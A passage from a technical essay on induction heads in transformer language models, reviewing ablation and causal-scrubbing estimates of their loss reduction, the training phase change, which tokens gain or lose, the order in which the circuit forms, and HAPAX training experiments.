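A researcher can also replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. This keeps the output within the range that later layers normally receive, but it can raise the loss in ways unrelated to removing induction. An induction head that has found a match in the other text may strongly promote a name that is irrelevant to this one. If it raised the logit of an irrelevant token by 5, and that token had a probability of 0.1% before, the loss on any other correct token would rise by 0.14 nats.

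Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, offer a way to choose between replacements. They call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input and so carries no information about the text. If two replacements are both total but one hurts performance more, the loss of the component can't account for all of the damage from that replacement. The least harmful replacement therefore gives the fairest estimate of what the component contributed.

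### How much of the gain comes from the textbook circuit

Redwood Research used a method called causal scrubbing to test how induction heads work in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The method starts from a hypothesis about which information matters, then replaces each input that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with its value from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change.

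They measured the loss only at positions where the current token was one after which induction tends to help. To choose these tokens, they compared a bigram table with a simple rule for adjusting it. Suppose the bigram table gives B a probability of $q$ after A, and A has already occurred several times in the text, followed by B in $m$ cases and by something else in $n$. The rule gives B a new probability $p$:

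$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \beta(m-n)$$

With $q = 0.05$, $\beta = 1$ and three earlier occurrences, all followed by B, the rule raises the probability of B to 0.51. If B comes again, the loss falls from 3.0 nats to 0.67. If something else had followed all three times and B now came, the loss would rise to 5.9. The researchers kept the tokens A for which the rule had a lower average loss than the table. They did not check whether copying succeeded at a particular position, so their measurement, unlike Arora and colleagues' recall hits, includes wrong copies.

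The original loss at the selected positions was 0.160 nats. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the outputs of two induction heads with their outputs on another text. Compared with these replacements, the heads' original outputs lowered the loss by 0.053 nats, equivalent to about 5% more probability on the correct token.

A loss of 0.160 is very low for such a small model. If it is an average over the selected positions alone, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.85, so these tokens must have been very easy to predict. The average may instead have counted other positions as zero, in which case the effect per selected position is larger than 0.053. This uncertainty makes the values in nats hard to compare with other measurements, but it doesn't affect the percentages that follow.

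The percentages give the share of the 0.053 nats that the model keeps when the induction heads can use only the information named by a hypothesis:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{hypothesis}}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The researchers began with the textbook circuit, which imposes three restrictions. The query comes only from the current token's embedding, the key only from what the previous-token head copied from one position back, and the copied content only from the embedding at the attended position. Tested separately, these restrictions recovered 51%, 79% and 90%. Together they recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194 nats.

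The researchers then allowed the heads to use more information:

| What the induction heads could use | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| The textbook circuit | 35% |
| Also the usual effect of the other first-layer heads on the same tokens | 62% |
| The last three tokens for both queries and keys | 76% |
| Also the actual outputs of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 91% |
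| The last three tokens, with those three heads treated in the queries as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| The same, with allowance for special cases in the previous-token head | 89% |

The hypothesis that recovered 91% was less specific than the two below it because it left several heads untouched. The researchers preferred a more precise account of what those heads did, even if it recovered slightly less.

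Some of the added information improves the matching. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so when the name recurs, both "D" and "urs" match by the time the model has to predict "ley", and two matching tokens are better evidence than one. The special cases are positions where the previous-token head does not simply attend to the token before. For example, in "I've" with a curly apostrophe, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

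A textbook circuit trained on its own would probably get more than 35% of the benefit, because it could adjust to the simpler input. In the network tested, many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so change its vector in a predictable way. The induction heads learned to use these changed vectors, but the test of the textbook hypothesis gives them part of their input without that change. Restoring the predictable changes raised the share from 35% to 62%, even though it gave the heads no information about additional tokens.

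The increase from 62% to 76% is more relevant to why the circuit forms. It suggests that matching on several tokens adds a benefit that a model might gain only after simple matching works. If so, the benefit measured in a finished model is larger than what is available when the circuit first forms.

*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) describes a closely related way of testing such hypotheses and applies it to induction heads in an attention-only transformer. The method removes the contributions of all paths that should be unimportant if the hypothesis is right, then compares the remaining network with the original. When the two differ, it traces the difference to particular paths so researchers can revise the hypothesis.

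### Why removal is not the same as never having had the circuit

Ablation and retraining answer different questions, but there is a relation between them. Let $L_{\text{with}}$ be the loss of the trained network, $L_{\text{ablated}}$ its loss after a complete removal of the circuit, and $L_{\text{best}}$ the lowest loss that any network of the same design could reach without the circuit. If the replacement is a constant, the ablated network is itself one of these networks without the circuit, so it can't do better than the best of them:

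$$L_{\text{best}} - L_{\text{with}} \;\le\; L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

The rise in loss after a complete ablation is therefore an upper limit on induction's benefit over the best alternative. The limit may be far above the true value, because the rest of the network learned its weights while the induction heads were present. In the earlier invented example, induction lowered the loss at the second "Aunt" by 0.69 nats compared with a copying head. Suppose the network never developed a good copying head because the induction head made one unnecessary. Switching off induction might then cut the probability of "Sally" from 0.90 to 0.02 and raise the loss by 3.8 nats, more than five times as much.

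Incomplete removal can cause an underestimate instead. Elhage and colleagues note that one head may appear to do nothing because another attends to the same token and performs the same role. If a second induction head in the example took over and still gave "Sally" a probability of 0.70, the loss would rise by only 0.25 nats, less than the true reduction of 0.69. The inequality would no longer apply, because the ablated network would still contain an induction circuit.

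Redwood's estimate of 0.053 nats could be too high, because the rest of the model had adapted to the two heads and their substituted outputs could themselves raise the loss. It could also be too low, because other heads may have continued to perform some induction. Training the model further with the outputs of all its induction heads held constant would remove much of the error from adaptation, provided that no new induction heads formed. The other heads could then learn to handle the easier cases by copying or with skip-trigrams, and the remaining rise in loss would be closer to what the circuit adds.

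## Which token positions and repeated passages gain

Induction heads copy from earlier text, so they should reduce loss more at later positions, and mostly on tokens that continue a repeated passage. Measurements at individual positions and tokens support both expectations, but they also show that some tokens become harder to predict once induction heads form.

### The phase change

In the multi-layer transformers that Olsson and colleagues trained, the in-context learning score (the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th) stays below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. It rises to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stays there for the rest of training. They call the short period of this rise the phase change. Induction heads form during the same period, as measured by the prefix-matching score, which is the average attention a head gives to the token it should copy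 in the random-sequence test.

Each further billion tokens of training usually lowers the loss by less than the one before. The only exception is the phase change, which produces the bump mentioned earlier. The phase change doesn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared when the researchers trained small models on a different dataset of only books. Its timing is less certain for the large models, because the researchers saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each. They doubled the number of training steps between snapshots, so the gap between two snapshots can be nearly as long as the phase change.

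Before the phase change, the loss falls over roughly the first 50 tokens of a text and then largely levels off. After the phase change, it keeps falling well past that point. This makes sense if the early model mostly uses context to work out general properties of the text, such as its language and document type. Fifty tokens are usually enough to establish those, whereas specific names and phrases keep accumulating as the text goes on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had already described a similar order of learning, in which a model picks up short-range information first and longer-range correlations later in training.

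### What a difference between two positions measures

An equal improvement at both positions leaves the score unchanged, so the 0.4 nats isn't the total benefit of induction. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) explains that if texts start at random points, predicting the 500th token from only the 49 tokens before it is about as hard as predicting the 50th token from everything before it. The score therefore measures how much the model gains from text further back than those 49 tokens. It misses most of the help that induction gives when a name recurs after only ten tokens.

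A rough calculation shows how the score might relate to the average loss. Suppose that the extra 0.25 nats that appear during the phase change are all due to induction, that the gain is zero up to token 50, and that it then grows with the logarithm of the position $i$:

$$g(i) = 0.25\,\frac{\ln(i/50)}{\ln 10}$$

This gives 0.25 nats at token 500. The average over a text of $N$ tokens is approximately

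$$\frac{0.25}{\ln 10}\left[\ln\frac{N}{50} - 1 + \frac{50}{N}\right]$$

The result depends heavily on the length of the text and on what happens after token 500:

| Assumed gain after token 500 | Average over 512 tokens | Average over 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing with the logarithm | 0.155 nats | 0.45 nats |
| Stays at 0.25 nats | 0.155 nats | 0.24 nats |

These numbers are illustrations, not measurements, and they leave out any gain that is equal at both positions.

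There is some evidence that the benefit of induction heads continues past token 500. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by prefix-matching score in models with up to 3 billion parameters. They set aside a few heads that are important for a different function and replaced the outputs of the top 9% with their averages. The resulting rise in loss grew with position over a context of 4,096 tokens.

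It probably grows more slowly than the logarithm, though. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well three long-context models predicted six books as the visible text increased. For one of them, Yi-6B-200K, doubling the context from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens lowered the average loss by 0.027 nats. The next four doublings lowered it by 0.023, 0.018, 0.013 and 0.009. The logarithmic assumption implies 0.075 nats for every doubling, even though the measured reductions include every use of distant text, not only induction. The 0.45 nats in the table is therefore probably too high, at least for books.

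Poor predictions at the beginning of a text can also raise the score, as in the earlier ablation example. Kapl and colleagues found a case of this without ablation when they compared the average loss over tokens 40–60 with the average over tokens 490–510. One of their models applies a block of layers twice in each pass, and its loss fell more between these positions than that of an ordinary model of the same depth. But its loss was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the context. It had more room to improve partly because its loss on early tokens was higher.

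### Why the score barely depends on model size

After the phase change, the score is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues checked whether this similarity depended on the positions they chose by comparing the last token of the 8,192-token context with various earlier ones, and the models still differed only slightly. Around token 100, the loss of the small models falls a little faster than that of the large ones.

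Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of this advantage in the first ten tokens. After that, models of all sizes lower their loss by roughly the same amount. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the early advantage arises partly because large models know more about the world and need less help from the context. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also found that larger models improve more quickly at early tokens.

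The same reduction may be more impressive in a large model because it starts from a lower loss, as Olsson and colleagues point out. In the earlier formula, a better model has a higher $q$, the probability that it would give the repeated token without copying, which leaves less to gain from each match. It may also be better at distinguishing reliable matches from unreliable ones, which increases the gain. There is no obvious reason for these effects to cancel so closely, and the near-constancy remains unexplained. It does suggest that very small networks can already achieve this part of the loss reduction, and that the many extra layers of a large model add little to it.

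### Tokens that get better and tokens that get worse

Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter book at the start and end of the phase change. Most changes were at tokens that occur several times. The model had become better at continuing a sequence it had already seen, and worse where a familiar token was followed by something new.

The model's tokenizer splits " The Dursleys" into four tokens, and the phrase appears several times in the paragraph. During the phase change, the loss on the last of the four drops sharply, while the loss at the first appearance of " Mrs Potter" rises. It rises because " Dursley" followed both earlier instances of " Mrs", so induction heads raise the probability of " Dursley" again.

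Copying can lower the average loss despite such errors, because a wrong copy usually raises the loss by less than a correct one lowers it. Suppose copying raises the probability of a candidate from 0.05 to 0.6. If the candidate is right, the loss falls by 2.5 nats. If it is wrong, the loss rises by only 0.87 nats, provided the probabilities of all other tokens fall by the same factor. Copying with this confidence therefore lowers the average loss as long as more than about a quarter of the candidates are right.

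One paragraph can't show how common each case is, but the larger sample from Hu and colleagues also contains many losses. When they doubled a trained model's context, between 40% and 55% of tokens became easier to predict, depending on the model and the length, and between 35% and 46% became harder. The small average improvement is the net result of these gains and losses. Their experiment measured the effect of more context on trained models, not the formation of induction heads.

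Loss tended to fall more on a token when it ended a phrase that was common in the added text. For each token, Hu and colleagues divided how often the five-token sequence ending in it occurred in the added text by how often it occurred in the original context. The rank correlation between this ratio and the fall in loss ranged from 0.31 to 0.53, which fits copying but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

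Nouns and adjectives gained most from the added text, while function words such as prepositions were usually among those that gained least. For most kinds of word, the first token gained more than the later ones. This is compatible with induction being especially useful inside names that a tokenizer has split, because the original context already contained at least 2,000 tokens. If "D", "urs" and "ley" appeared together in that context, a model can complete the name without another example from further back. The added text may still help the model predict that the name is about to appear.

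### Number of repeats, length of the match and distance

A sequence that has occurred many times is easier to continue than one that has occurred once. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* reports that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1, which reduces the loss on that token by about 3.5 nats. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found the same nearly steady rise with the number of earlier repetitions, including in text a model had generated itself and started to repeat.

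A repeated sentence gives a model many clues that it is in a repeat. To test which ones matter, *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* fixed some tokens of a random sentence and randomly replaced the rest in each repetition. When two fixed tokens were adjacent, several repetitions raised the average probability from about 0 to 0.4. When other tokens separated them, it rose only to about 0.2, and the size of the gap made little difference. Fixing four tokens instead of two increased the effect.

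A textbook induction head can help predict Y only when Y directly follows X, so comparing adjacent and separated tokens helps show how much matching the preceding token contributes. If a random token stands between X and Y, the token just before Y is new each time and has no earlier match. A model can still learn from the text that Y occurs often, which a copying head in a single layer can also detect. Doubling the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, so roughly that much may come from matching the preceding token. This estimate is rough because large models have other ways to use a separated token, and an average probability can't be converted exactly into an average loss.

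Loss on a repeated token also falls more when more of the text before it matches the earlier passage. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, tested this with short stories in which someone reads a list such as "patience, notion, movie", takes a coffee break, and reads the list again. In a model with 70 million parameters, loss on the second reading was 62% lower for the first noun and 95% lower for the last.

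Both "notion" and "movie" follow a comma, so a model can't identify which noun comes next by matching the comma alone, but it can by matching "patience" and the comma. The improvement later in the list therefore suggests that the model uses more than one matching token, or that it becomes more confident once it has recognized a repeat.

The timing of the reduction in loss on repeated nouns agrees with the phase change. In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the reduction began after about 1 billion training tokens. In the larger models it levelled off at about 4 billion, when the loss on a repeated noun was close to zero. The two smallest models needed about 20 billion and ended with a reduction of around 80%. When the second list contained unrelated nouns, the loss changed by less than 10%, so more context alone does not explain the effect.

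An earlier study with the same kind of list, *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022), also changed the order of the nouns. This separates the gain from repeating the words from the gain from repeating their order, because a reordered list keeps the words but changes which word comes before each one. Reordered lists gained less than exact repeats. They also became harder to predict as they got longer, which exact repeats generally did not. A model that can predict only that one of the earlier nouns will come next must divide its probability among all of them. Going from three equally likely nouns to ten would add 1.2 nats of loss, an increase that a model avoids if it can follow the original order.

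In that study, transformers retrieved the list about equally well whatever the length and content of the text in between, although scrambling this text made them worse at retrieving the order. The small effect of length fits the mechanism, which depends on a matching token and not on its distance. Training scale did matter, as a transformer trained on the relatively small WikiText-103 collection gained much less from repeats.

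In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes an experiment that directly estimated how much of an induction head's benefit comes from one-token matches. The researchers replaced the attention weights of an induction head in a two-layer model, so that it attended only to exact one-token matches and to the first token of the text. This preserved about 65% of the loss reduction that disappeared when they removed the head, and adding two-token matches preserved another 10%. The 65% is higher than the 35% recovered in Redwood's later test of the textbook circuit, probably because this experiment simplified only where the head attends and didn't change the information it copies.

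### Positions that copying cannot predict

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which they define as any fall in loss at later positions. Many researchers use the term more narrowly for learning a task from examples in the prompt. The score could track both kinds of learning if the phase change improved a model's use of context in general. Şahin and colleagues tested this by recalculating the score without texts in which the 50th or 500th token completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred, so that exact copying could predict neither token.

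The ordinary billion-parameter model's score on all texts jumps early in training, as usual. Its score on the restricted set doesn't jump, and is statistically indistinguishable from that of a second model trained without any reward for predicting copyable tokens. The main results come from one training run of each kind, but two additional runs showed similar trends.

The jump in the usual score therefore comes mostly from copying. This supports Olsson and colleagues on their own definition of in-context learning, since copying lowers the loss at later positions. It also makes the score a poor measure of in-context learning in the narrower sense of learning from examples. Kapl and colleagues found the same separation by removing heads. Removing induction heads had the larger effect on the score in all three of their main models, but removing function-vector heads had the larger effect on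 learning from examples. Function-vector heads carry information about which task the examples demonstrate.

But the restricted score is also biased, because it leaves out the positions where copying works and keeps those like " Mrs Potter", where an earlier match points to the wrong token. These misleading matches should be more common at token 500 than at token 50, because there is more text to match. If the phase change brought some general improvement in the use of context, wrong copies could hide it. Wrong copies do seem to raise the loss, since the ordinary model had a higher loss at these positions than the model trained without a reward for copying. A cleaner test would use only positions where the current token is new to the text, so that there is nothing to copy.

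### Copying words instead of tokens

Exact pairs of tokens also miss repeats that preserve the meaning but not the wording. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that large models have separate heads for such repeats. Unlike the familiar token-level induction heads, these concept-level induction heads copy a whole word or name, even if it consists of several tokens. In one example, the text repeats a phrase that ends in "the windowpane", and the model splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model reaches "the" for the second time, token-level heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while concept-level heads attend to "ane", where the model has finished combining the pieces into a word.

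The researchers found these heads by taking each head's output just before a repeated word and inserting it into a run on a text where the word had not occurred before. If this raised the probability of the word's second token, the head was probably carrying information about more than the next token. To find token-level heads, they used random tokens instead and measured the probability of the first one. Few heads ranked high in both tests.

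Without its strongest token-level heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate lists of words. Without its strongest concept-level heads, it could still copy nonsense but became worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms. With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it had been asked to repeat exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed a similar division in the word-list tests, but the effects of removing token-level heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

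Llama-2-7B still copied ordinary English words well after either the token-level or the concept-level heads were removed, so each group can apparently copy these words without the other. The prefix-matching score uses random tokens and therefore mainly identifies token-level heads. Removing only those heads can leave concept-level copying in place, so in large models the rise in loss may understate how much the model gains from repeated names and phrases. Feucht and colleagues measured accuracy, not loss, so their results don't show how large this understatement is. The two kinds of head may also be related in how they develop, since some of the strongest concept-level heads in OLMo-2-7B had high token-copying scores earlier in training, although this pattern was less clear in Pythia.

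## The order in which the parts of the circuit form

Gradient descent responds only to how a small change in the current weights would alter the loss, so a large reduction in loss from the finished circuit cannot by itself guide training towards it. Matching in an induction head doesn't lower the loss unless an earlier head has stored which token came before, and storing that information doesn't help unless a later computation uses it.

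Training could overcome this in two ways. A previous-token head might lower the loss by itself, in a way unrelated to induction. Or the random starting weights might already contain a weak version of the whole circuit, so that strengthening either head slightly improves the predictions. Researchers look for signs of both in checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

### Bigrams, n-grams, then the two heads

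In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile. They divided its training into stages by tracking the local learning coefficient, which roughly estimates how many independent directions of change in the weights affect the loss. A higher coefficient indicates a more complex model, and a stage ends where the coefficient briefly levels off. They set these stages without using any knowledge of the model's heads, then checked what the model had learned in each one.

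By step 900 the model had learned bigram statistics. Its predictions were closest to those of a bigram table at about this point, when its loss against the table was only 0.3 nats above the minimum. Until then, removing position information made no difference to the loss. Afterwards the model began to rely on position information and became much better at completing common sequences of three or four tokens, such as "L", "in", "ux". Skip-trigrams may have formed in the same stage, but the researchers did not measure them.

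Two first-layer heads then began to attend strongly to the previous token. Two second-layer heads developed the attention pattern of induction heads only after that, and the in-context learning score improved as they did. A single training run therefore goes through the simpler predictors in roughly the order that adding layers makes them available.

An earlier version of the paper, by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, gives the change in test loss for each stage. The last two columns follow from it by division:

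| Training steps | Main development | Change in loss (nats) | Per 1,000 steps | Per doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Bigram statistics | −2.33 | −2.59 | – |
| 900–6,500 | Longer n-grams | −1.22 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.47 |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | −0.40 | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| 17,000–50,000 | None identified | −0.34 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

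Per step, the loss fell about twice as fast while the previous-token heads were forming as it did while the induction heads were forming. Per doubling of training time, it fell at nearly the same rate from step 900 to step 17,000. These averages show no long period in which the model built half the circuit while its loss stayed flat. The boundary at step 8,500 does split the induction bump into a part with little change in loss and a part with a clear drop, but the first part is less than a quarter as long as the second.

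The 0.18-nat fall in loss can't be attributed to the previous-token heads, because the rest of the model was still learning, and learning n-grams alone could account for a fall of this size. For the same reason, the 0.58-nat fall over the two stages together doesn't measure how much the circuit reduces loss.

The loss figures come from one run, though the first four stages appeared in all five runs that Hoogland and colleagues trained from different random starts. The exact boundaries between stages depend on how they smoothed the coefficient and how often they saved checkpoints.

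The coefficient rose by 49 over the first two stages, then unexpectedly fell by 1.6 while the previous-token heads were forming, which suggests that the model became slightly simpler. The researchers suspect that interaction between the heads caused the drop, but they have no firm explanation. The coefficient also dropped in a one-layer model shortly before a bump in its loss, so such a drop isn't specific to two-layer circuits.

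### Growth before the attention patterns change

The two halves of the circuit started to connect long before either was visible in the attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues calculated K-composition scores from the weights. These measure how strongly the keys of a second-layer head depend on the directions in which a first-layer head writes. During the n-gram stage, the scores were already rising between the heads that would become previous-token heads and those that would become induction heads.

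The other heads were specializing too. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applied the coefficient to individual heads of this model. The heads' curves started out similar and then separated by type. Of the eight heads in the second layer, two became induction heads, and ablations showed that the other six mainly predict n-grams and skip n-grams. This fits Elhage and colleagues' idea of competition for places in the second layer, although it doesn't show how much loss a head would have removed in each role.

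Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, tested whether the circuit's heads could be picked out in the same model by how they respond to data. Their measure, called susceptibility, comes from making many small random changes to one head's weights:

$$\chi = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\Delta L,\ \ell - L\big)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much a change raises the average loss $L$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one particular token. If damage to the head raises the loss on that token more than it raises the average loss, $\chi$ is negative, which suggests that the head helps predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

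The researchers calculated these values for 20,000 tokens from each of several collections of text and looked for the main patterns of variation across heads. In the largest pattern, all heads responded alike. The second separated five heads from the other eleven. The five were the two previous-token heads, the two induction heads and a head that attends to the current token. The same pattern separated repeated pairs of tokens from word endings in the text. The researchers counted a repeated pair only if a bigram table gave its second token a probability of at most 5%, which excludes many repeats that a model could predict without copying.

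The second pattern picked out the induction circuit in all four runs the researchers examined, even though different heads played the roles in each. It accounts for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The researchers already knew from ablations which heads to expect, so the result is more a confirmation of the earlier identification than a discovery of the circuit.

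*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) followed the same values through training. Average susceptibilities to repeated pairs began to rise slowly around step 2,000, then rapidly just before step 10,000. K-composition between the relevant heads also grew gradually from about step 2,000, and its slope changed near step 8,500. The induction heads' attention scores changed mostly after that step. The circuit's apparently sudden formation therefore followed several thousand steps of slow growth.

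We would expect this if a weak version of the circuit had been slightly reducing the loss since early in training. But there are other explanations. For example, two heads can come to use the same directions because both need information about common tokens, which would raise their composition score without any induction. Susceptibilities also don't show how much the circuit reduced the loss. Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a head's susceptibility to a token and the rise in that token's loss when they removed the head.

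### Supplying parts of the circuit from the start

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened during training to find out which parts of the circuit delay the formation of others. Their two-layer attention-only transformers received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of those two characters. The task was to give that character's label. Characters and labels were paired at random in every sequence, so memorizing the pairs was useless.

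The network soon learned to split its probability between the two labels it had just seen, which gave a loss of 0.69 nats. The loss then plateaued before falling abruptly to nearly zero as induction heads formed. Throughout the plateau, the circuit would have reduced the loss by about 0.69 nats per prediction, but the size of this possible reduction did not make the circuit form quickly.

The researchers divided the circuit into three parts: a previous-token step in the first layer, and matching and copying in the second. Matching finds the right label, and copying turns that label into a prediction. The researchers "clamped" some parts, fixing them at their ideal behaviour from the first step of training, and trained the rest with gradient descent. In these runs, only one second-layer head could become an induction head.

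| Clamped from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then an abrupt fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token only | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | A sharper fall, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | A short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and matching | Smoothly |
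| The previous-token step and copying | Almost smoothly |

Each part is fairly easy to learn when the others already work. The delay arises because improving one part hardly changes the loss while the other two barely function. The copying step matters more than earlier accounts suggested. Most of them treated it as easy and concentrated on matching.

Adding more classes of character to the data made the network slower to learn matching but not copying, presumably because it had more characters to tell apart. Adding more possible labels slowed only copying. Either change delayed the abrupt fall in the full network's loss. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models in the same way, by making copying harder.

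These delays show that the payoff alone doesn't determine when the circuit forms, because the payoff stayed the same. Each sequence still contained two labels, so choosing correctly instead of guessing between them still lowered the loss by 0.69 nats. The timing changed because the parts became harder to learn. The network also learned the task later when the researchers allowed only one second-layer head to operate.

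*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task* (Reddy, 2023) gives a related explanation for a similar task, in which performance also improved abruptly when an induction head formed. Reddy attributes the jump to three nested nonlinear steps that the network learns in sequence, with progress on each making the next easier to learn. Singh and colleagues describe Reddy's supporting measurements as correlational because they were taken during ordinary training. In their own experiments, they control the parts of the circuit directly, and they divide it somewhat differently.

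### What a previous-token head gains by itself

Singh and colleagues assume that neither head is useful alone. This is nearly true by design in their task, because knowing which character came before a label doesn't help unless the network can match it to the final character. But in ordinary text, the token before the current one often helps predict the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "ux" has a probability of 0.001 after "in" alone but 0.2 after "L" and "in". A head that copies "L" to the position of "in" can lower the loss on "ux" by 5.3 nats without a second layer.

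The one-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues supports this. At step 900, it began to use positions and to predict the same three- and four-token sequences better, as the two-layer model did, though it had no second layer in which an induction head could form. Attention to nearby tokens must therefore reduce the loss even without an induction head. However, a head need not attend only to the previous token. It can also learn n-grams by spreading its attention over the last few tokens, and the two-layer model's position vectors developed in a way that makes this easy.

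Some heads in the two-layer model began to attend more to the previous token during the n-gram stage. The later version of the paper places these heads in the first layer, while the earlier version places them in the second. If the earlier version is right, the heads must have attended to the previous token for some purpose other than induction, because a two-layer model has no later heads that could use their output.

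The evidence is weaker for the two heads that joined the circuit. Their attention to the previous token rose mainly after step 6,500, when the model had already become much better at predicting n-grams. The checkpoints are consistent with either the heads improving on rarer sequences by then or their growing connection to the induction heads reinforcing this attention.

The circuit also needs more than useful attention. A head can help predict "ux" just by raising its logit, but to support induction it must write the identity of "L" in a form that a later head can match. One output could do both if it differed enough from token to token, but the later head would still have to learn to read it. In Singh and colleagues' task, supplying perfect attention to the previous token had little effect on when the circuit formed. If language models behave similarly, learning trigrams might give them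 the attention pattern the circuit needs without making the circuit form much sooner.

Joining word pieces is a special case of n-gram prediction, and this model has unusually many pieces to join. The researchers derived its vocabulary from GPT-2's but kept only 5,000 tokens, about a tenth as many, so it splits many words that GPT-2 would keep whole. In models with larger vocabularies, a previous-token head probably reduces loss less apart from its role in induction, though this separate benefit may still exist in another form. The concept-level induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found read a whole word from its last piece, so earlier components must already have combined the pieces, and previous-token heads could help do this.

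### Why the order does not establish the cause

The part of the circuit that appears first did not necessarily form because it was useful by itself. Singh and colleagues showed that checkpoints can be misleading by measuring the copying step in two ways. When they gave each checkpoint from an ordinary run a perfect induction attention pattern and recorded the loss, copying seemed to emerge abruptly. But the network learned copying smoothly when they supplied the same pattern throughout training. The abruptness in the ordinary run came from the rest of the circuit, because copying had little effect on the loss until matching worked.

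The same caution applies to previous-token heads, because two accounts predict the order seen in the checkpoints. The heads could form first because they help the model predict trigrams, and then make induction possible. Or a barely working induction circuit could already reduce the loss, so that training strengthens both halves, and the first-layer half becomes visible sooner.

One way to test whether previous-token heads form because of induction is to train a model whose second layer cannot read their output. If the heads still form, induction cannot be the reason. Another way is to remove the reward for copying, as Şahin and colleagues did, and examine which parts of the circuit remain.

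## Experiments that change how much copying pays

If induction heads form because they lower the loss, changing how much they can lower it should change whether they form, and perhaps when. Researchers can test this without altering the network by changing the training text or how much particular tokens count in the loss.

### Dropping the tokens that copying predicts

Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on the Pile but left out of the loss each token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the context, so correct copying by induction no longer reduced the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. The model still read these tokens as input but received no gradient from predicting them. They call this HAPAX training, after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. A token that recurred after a different token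 stayed in the loss, because exact induction cannot predict it. The simpler copying heads that a single layer can form could therefore still reduce the loss.

Training on a third fewer tokens might weaken a model anyway, so the researchers also trained a control that dropped the same number of tokens from each context at random. To test copying, they showed each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether it predicted the last. The table gives the results at step 5,000, where the control run ended:

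| Training | Copying accuracy | Validation loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens dropped | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Random dropping hardly mattered, so the HAPAX model copied badly because of which tokens the researchers dropped, not how many.

HAPAX also produced fewer attention heads with high prefix-matching scores. With ordinary training, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80%, and the scores jumped early in training. With HAPAX, only one head did, after a gradual rise over 1,800 steps. In two further pairs of runs, ordinary training produced 8 and 9 such heads, and HAPAX produced 1 and 2.

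The HAPAX model still learned some copying, as its accuracy was 86% below the ordinary model's at step 5,000 but only 66% below at the end of training. Near-duplicates may explain part of this, since the exact rule treats "National" with and without a leading space as different tokens. When the researchers also dropped pairs that matched only approximately, which removed 52.5% of all tokens, the final accuracy was 89% below the ordinary model's.

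### Why the loss gap overstates the payoff

The HAPAX model's validation loss is 1.09 nats higher than the ordinary model's, and random dropping accounts for only about 0.03 nats of that. The rest is several times larger than the earlier estimates of how much induction lowers the loss, and the way HAPAX selects tokens gives good reason to doubt that it measures the same thing.

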